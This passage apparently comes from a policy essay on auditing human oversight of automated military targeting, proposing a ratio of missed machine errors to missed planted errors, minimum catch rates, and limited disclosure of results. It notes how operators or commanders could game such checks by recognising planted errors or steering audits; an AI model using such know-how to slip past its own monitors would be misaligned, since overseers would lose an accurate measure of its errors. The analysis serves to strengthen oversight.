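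ratio = share of the machine's own errors that operators miss / share of planted errors that they miss

A ratio of 1 means that operators miss the machine's errors and planted errors at the same rate. If they missed 45% of the machine's errors and 15% of planted ones, the ratio would be 3. The planted errors might then be too easy, or the operators might be fooled by the same pictures that fooled the machine. In either case, their catch rate on planted errors would overstate how well they catch the machine's errors. The rubber-stamping unit's ratio is about 1, so its planted errors seem realistic. The well-supervised unit has found too few real errors for a useful ratio, so it would have to combine data from several quarters.

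A third unit might have an excellent machine and operators who barely check it. If only five of its 10,000 announcements were wrong, an audit of 1,000 unvetoed engagements would probably find no errors. The planted errors would still show that the operators caught only 10%. This unit does little harm for now, but its commander shouldn't count on the operators if the software gets worse.

For this reason, an armed force would need two limits. A limit on the share of attacks that are wrong would protect people today, and the third unit would meet it easily. A minimum catch rate would protect them when the machine starts to fail. Both limits could depend on the mission and be stricter for a street with people in it than for missile defence at sea. They would define the directive's "appropriate levels" of judgement in numbers.

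These numbers would also be targets, so Goodhart's law would apply to them. Operators could learn to recognise planted errors, and a commander could steer investigators towards easy strikes. People outside the unit should therefore choose the cases and the samples. Ghanem also advises treating test sets as sensitive and changing them regularly, because an adversary who learns their contents can exploit that knowledge.

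The EDPS discusses a proposal for institutions to share the results of tests on their human oversight. A military couldn't safely publish all of its results. If operators failed to recognize 80% of inflatable tanks as decoys, for example, an enemy could exploit that weakness. The military could give the details to inspectors and legislators, and publish how many units met the minimum standard.
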